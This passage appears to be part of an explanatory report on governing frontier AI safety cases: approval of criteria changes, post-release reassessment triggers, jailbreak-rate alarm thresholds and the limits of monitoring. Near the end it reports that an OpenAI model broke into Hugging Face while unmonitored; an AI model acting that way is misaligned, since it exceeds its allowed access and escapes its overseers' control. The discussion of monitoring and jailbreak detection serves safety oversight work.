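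Giving notice of a change achieves little unless someone can refuse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can refuse, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success. An evaluator that will run the test, such as METR or Apollo Research, would be more independent. If loosening the criteria required the evaluator's agreement, the developer would have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the release. However, the evaluator would need secure funding to be able to refuse, and a developer in a hurry might look for a different evaluator.

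Outsiders need a criterion's original text to judge a change to it, whoever approves the change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model because it keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find at least as many serious jailbreaks internally as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported meeting it in October, after a comparison with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can check that comparison against the original goal. Anthropic also says it will try not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious *simply because* it can't achieve it, which would be a useful rule for acceptance criteria too.

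### Reassessing a model after release

A safety case can go out of date as new tools and jailbreaks appear, even if the criteria stay the same. Fixed triggers require the developer to reassess it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws mainly on the EU Code, suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools or wider access. The developer would repeat the full assessment of its most capable public model at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and would review the framework itself at least once a year.

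Event-based triggers catch changes that the developer makes. The six-monthly assessment covers changes made by everyone else, but a new jailbreak can spread within days. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues therefore propose linking the safety case to live measurements. They borrow the idea of a safety performance indicator from UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. When the metric crosses the threshold, software flags the claim and everything in the argument that depends on it, and people then decide what to do.

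For example, a safety case might claim that outsiders find no more than two serious jailbreaks a month. The developer has to choose the count at which it will stop believing this. If jailbreaks turn up independently, the trade-off looks like this:

| Monthly count that raises an alarm | False alarms, if the true rate is still 2 | Average time to an alarm, if the true rate has doubled to 4 |
|---|---|---|
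| 5 or more | About one every 19 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 or more | About one every 5 years | 4.7 months |

A developer that wants few false alarms will be slow to notice that its safeguards have become half as good. In the misuse safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, yearly risk crossed the limit about three months after the safeguards collapsed completely. With that much time, the first alarm might be just in time and the second would usually be too late. The alarm level is therefore another acceptance criterion, and the developer should set it before release along with the rest.

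Some indicators change only after the danger has arrived. Anthropic at first warned in the filing for its public offering that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Zinner notes that a week later the company added that this had already happened. A benchmark trend can show faster progress only once the faster research has produced a model. For such risks, a developer needs earlier signs, such as the share of its research done by AI, or must act on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November.

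Monitoring covers only what the developer thought worth monitoring. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A live safety case for that model would therefore have raised no alarm. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still matters most for severe harms, since an indicator that detects a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. For those harms, the developer needs indicators of near misses and needs to treat missing data as an alarm.
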